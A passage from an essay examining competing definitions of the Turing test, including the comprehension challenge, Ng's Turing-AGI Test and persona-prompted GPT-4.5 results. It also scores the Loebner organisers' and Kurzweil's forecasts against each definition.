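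The comprehension challenge needed a fair way to choose its questions. In *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, Paritosh and Marcus (2016) adapted the imitation game to produce them. A "reader" and a judge have seen the programme, but a "guesser" has not. The reader and the guesser answer the same questions, and the judge tries to tell which of them is the reader. After each round the answers go up on a shared board, so the guesser gradually learns the story. The game ends when the judge can do no better than chance. By then the board should cover nearly everything a viewer would know, and the questions on it become the exam for the machines.

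Nobody has fully built the challenge. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* (2025), Marcus put the cost at $25 million to $50 million and was willing to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance. Until somebody pays for it, no machine can pass, however capable, and nobody can score a forecast that uses it as a milestone.

### From talking to working

In January 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test (Ng, 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*). A judge designs several days of work that a person could do on a computer with an internet connection. The machine might train as a call-centre operator, for example, then take calls and receive feedback. It passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

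Ng objects that Loebner judges rewarded programs for imitating typing errors, and that companies tune their models to published benchmarks. In his test, as in Turing's, the judge can ask for anything and doesn't reveal it in advance. But the machine can pass without pretending to be human. Ng also complains that companies claim to be close to artificial general intelligence by using a much less demanding definition than the public has in mind.

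An article in *Science* in August 2026, by José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues, would give up imitation altogether. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre, lists three standards to replace it:

- Diversity: do the system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role?
- Partnership: does working with it make people more capable, or does it make them dependent?
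- Systemicity: is its use good for society as a whole, including in the long run?

These are sensible questions about a technology that more than a billion people use. But none of them has a pass mark, so a forecaster would have to invent one before predicting when the technology would reach it.

### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that people have redefined intelligence as AI has improved. Chess mattered less as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue beat the world champion, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test received little news coverage. In an August 2024 essay, quoted by afairless (2024) in *What I Read*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had predicted that the test would probably become "yet another casualty of our shifting conceptions of intelligence".

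There is also experimental evidence that people redefine what separates humans from machines. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 400 people read an article about AI and a similar number read one about trees. Those who read about AI rated traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality, as more essential to being human. But the participants were rating human traits, not choosing tests for machines, so the study shows only that people are tempted to change the milestone.

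We first need to check whether each definition came before or after a machine had met a looser one. The last two columns of the table are for five-minute, three-party games.

| Definition | Written | Had a machine passed 30%? | Had a machine passed 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's "no questions barred" | 1952 | No | No |
| Two-hour interviews in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2002 | No | No |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | No | No |
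| Comprehension challenge | June 2014 | Yes, days earlier | No |
| Metaculus' long, adversarial test | 2022 | Yes | No |
| 30-minute games with chosen topics | 2022 | Yes | No |
| Turing-AGI Test | January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Diversity, partnership and systemicity | August 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Only the two proposals from 2026 came after a machine had passed half its games, and neither is about conversation. The comprehension challenge has the most suspicious date, but Goostman's faults were plain in its transcripts. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs an ant has, it replied, "Something between 2 and 4." Marcus has also been consistent, since he dismissed GPT-4.5 in 2025 for much the same reasons he had dismissed Goostman.

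Levesque, later a critic of the Turing test, told Bawagan (2021) that in the late 1970s he and his colleagues believed a machine able to pass it would have completed their work and many other people's too. He had changed his mind by 2011, when there was no success to explain away. Goostman's result came three years later.

Other researchers may never have accepted the test as a goal. In *Intelligence is not deception*, Pantsar (2025) observes that almost every AI textbook presents the test as important, yet reports of programs passing it have had little effect. Researchers may have lost interest once machines began to pass, but at least some had lost interest long before. Marcus quotes Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing was "not a sensible goal" for the field.

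Bets and forecasting questions need strict wording for a simpler reason: somebody has to decide who won. Kurzweil expected the machine to pass when he wrote the rules of his bet, so he had no reason to deny it a victory. Money also led to stricter terms in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, though neither company is sceptical about AI. OpenAI's charter describes the company's goal in a single phrase, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but under the terms the companies agreed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached that goal.

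The definition changed for different reasons. The bet and the Metaculus questions needed criteria that would allow a clear ruling. The Winograd schemas failed as a stand-in, as did chess, because Deep Blue could do nothing else. Moving the goalposts could plausibly explain why GPT-4.5's success received so little attention, but it doesn't explain the written definitions well.

### What does a pass measure?

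Many experts think a pass measures only how easily people are fooled. Speakers at a 2025 Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper were nearly unanimous that the test is meaningless and always was, according to The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* Their main argument was that people see minds in almost anything, including puppets. However, malm, who attended, notes in *75 Years of the Turing Test* that the speakers were mostly academics, with few from industry, so the choice of speakers may partly explain the near-unanimity.

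Communications of the ACM reported that Sarah Dillon of Cambridge University told the meeting that language models make the Turing test irrelevant because they only predict what comes next in a sequence. She was objecting to how the machine works, which the test deliberately hides from the judge. In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière also argues that behaviour is not enough, and that researchers who want to show that a system is intelligent need to study the mechanisms that produce its behaviour.

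Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, defends Turing without claiming that language models are intelligent. He points out that we judge other people by what they say and do, without examining their neurons. He also accepts that passing the test depends on the judge, just as a good cook may lose a contest by serving blue cheese to a judge who hates it.

Rapaport distinguishes "credulous" judges, who chat in a friendly way, from "incredulous" ones, who know about AI and probe for weaknesses. Language models have convinced the credulous public but generally not the incredulous experts, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a machine has passed "the" Turing test. He thinks whether people take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, because it affects how far they trust the machine. So even if the test measures credulity, as critics say, he thinks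 the result is worth knowing.

The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* claims that passing the Turing test is good evidence of intelligence, but failing it is not good evidence against it. A machine might fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as refusing to lie about being a machine.

The experiments partly support both sides. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that GPT-4.5 passed 73% of the time with a persona prompt and ELIZA only 23%. If only gullibility mattered, the same judges would have been fooled equally often by both programs, so the machine's ability matters too. But without the persona prompt, which did not improve the model's reasoning, GPT-4.5 passed only 36% of the time. In an earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that judges based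 their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and social and emotional traits (27%).

Marcus overstates his case when he says that ELIZA beat ChatGPT without a persona in the 2025 experiments. ELIZA finished ahead of GPT-4o by only 23% to 21%, which is too small a difference to show that it did better, and well behind GPT-4.5.

Passing a short test is therefore good evidence that a machine can come across as an ordinary person, but much weaker evidence that it can reason. This limitation matters a great deal for predictions of intelligent machines, but less for predictions about conversation, because coming across as a person is a large part of what people were predicting.

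### Two forecasts under three definitions

In 1991 the organisers of the Loebner contest said they were "confident that within 10 to 20 years", or between 2001 and 2011, a system would pass their "electronic litmus test". In 1999 Kurzweil forecast 2029. The table shows how both forecasts score against three definitions.

| Definition | Date met | Organisers: 2001–2011 | Kurzweil: 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
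| Five minutes, three-party, above 30% | June 2014 | −13 to −3 years | +15 years |
| Five minutes, three-party, 50% | March 2025 | −24 to −14 years | +4 years |
| Two-hour interviews under the bet's rules | Not yet | At least 15 years too early | Open |

Depending on the definition, Kurzweil's prediction was much too late, was roughly right or could still come true. The organisers' prediction was within three years at best, and at least 14 years too early under the stricter definitions. The organisers were the better forecasters if 30% is enough, but Kurzweil was better if the machine has to pass half its games.

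The fairest definition to use is the one the forecaster had in mind. For Kurzweil that is probably the two-hour test, because he wrote its rules only three years after making the forecast and long before any machine had passed a shorter one. The organisers' definition is less clear, since their "litmus test" could mean Turing's open game or their own contest, with its fixed topics and polite judges. If they meant the contest, their forecast was 10 to 20 years too late, because a program fooled half the judges that same year. If "confident" meant 90%, their Brier score is 0.01 under their own contest's rules and 0.81 under every definition in the table.
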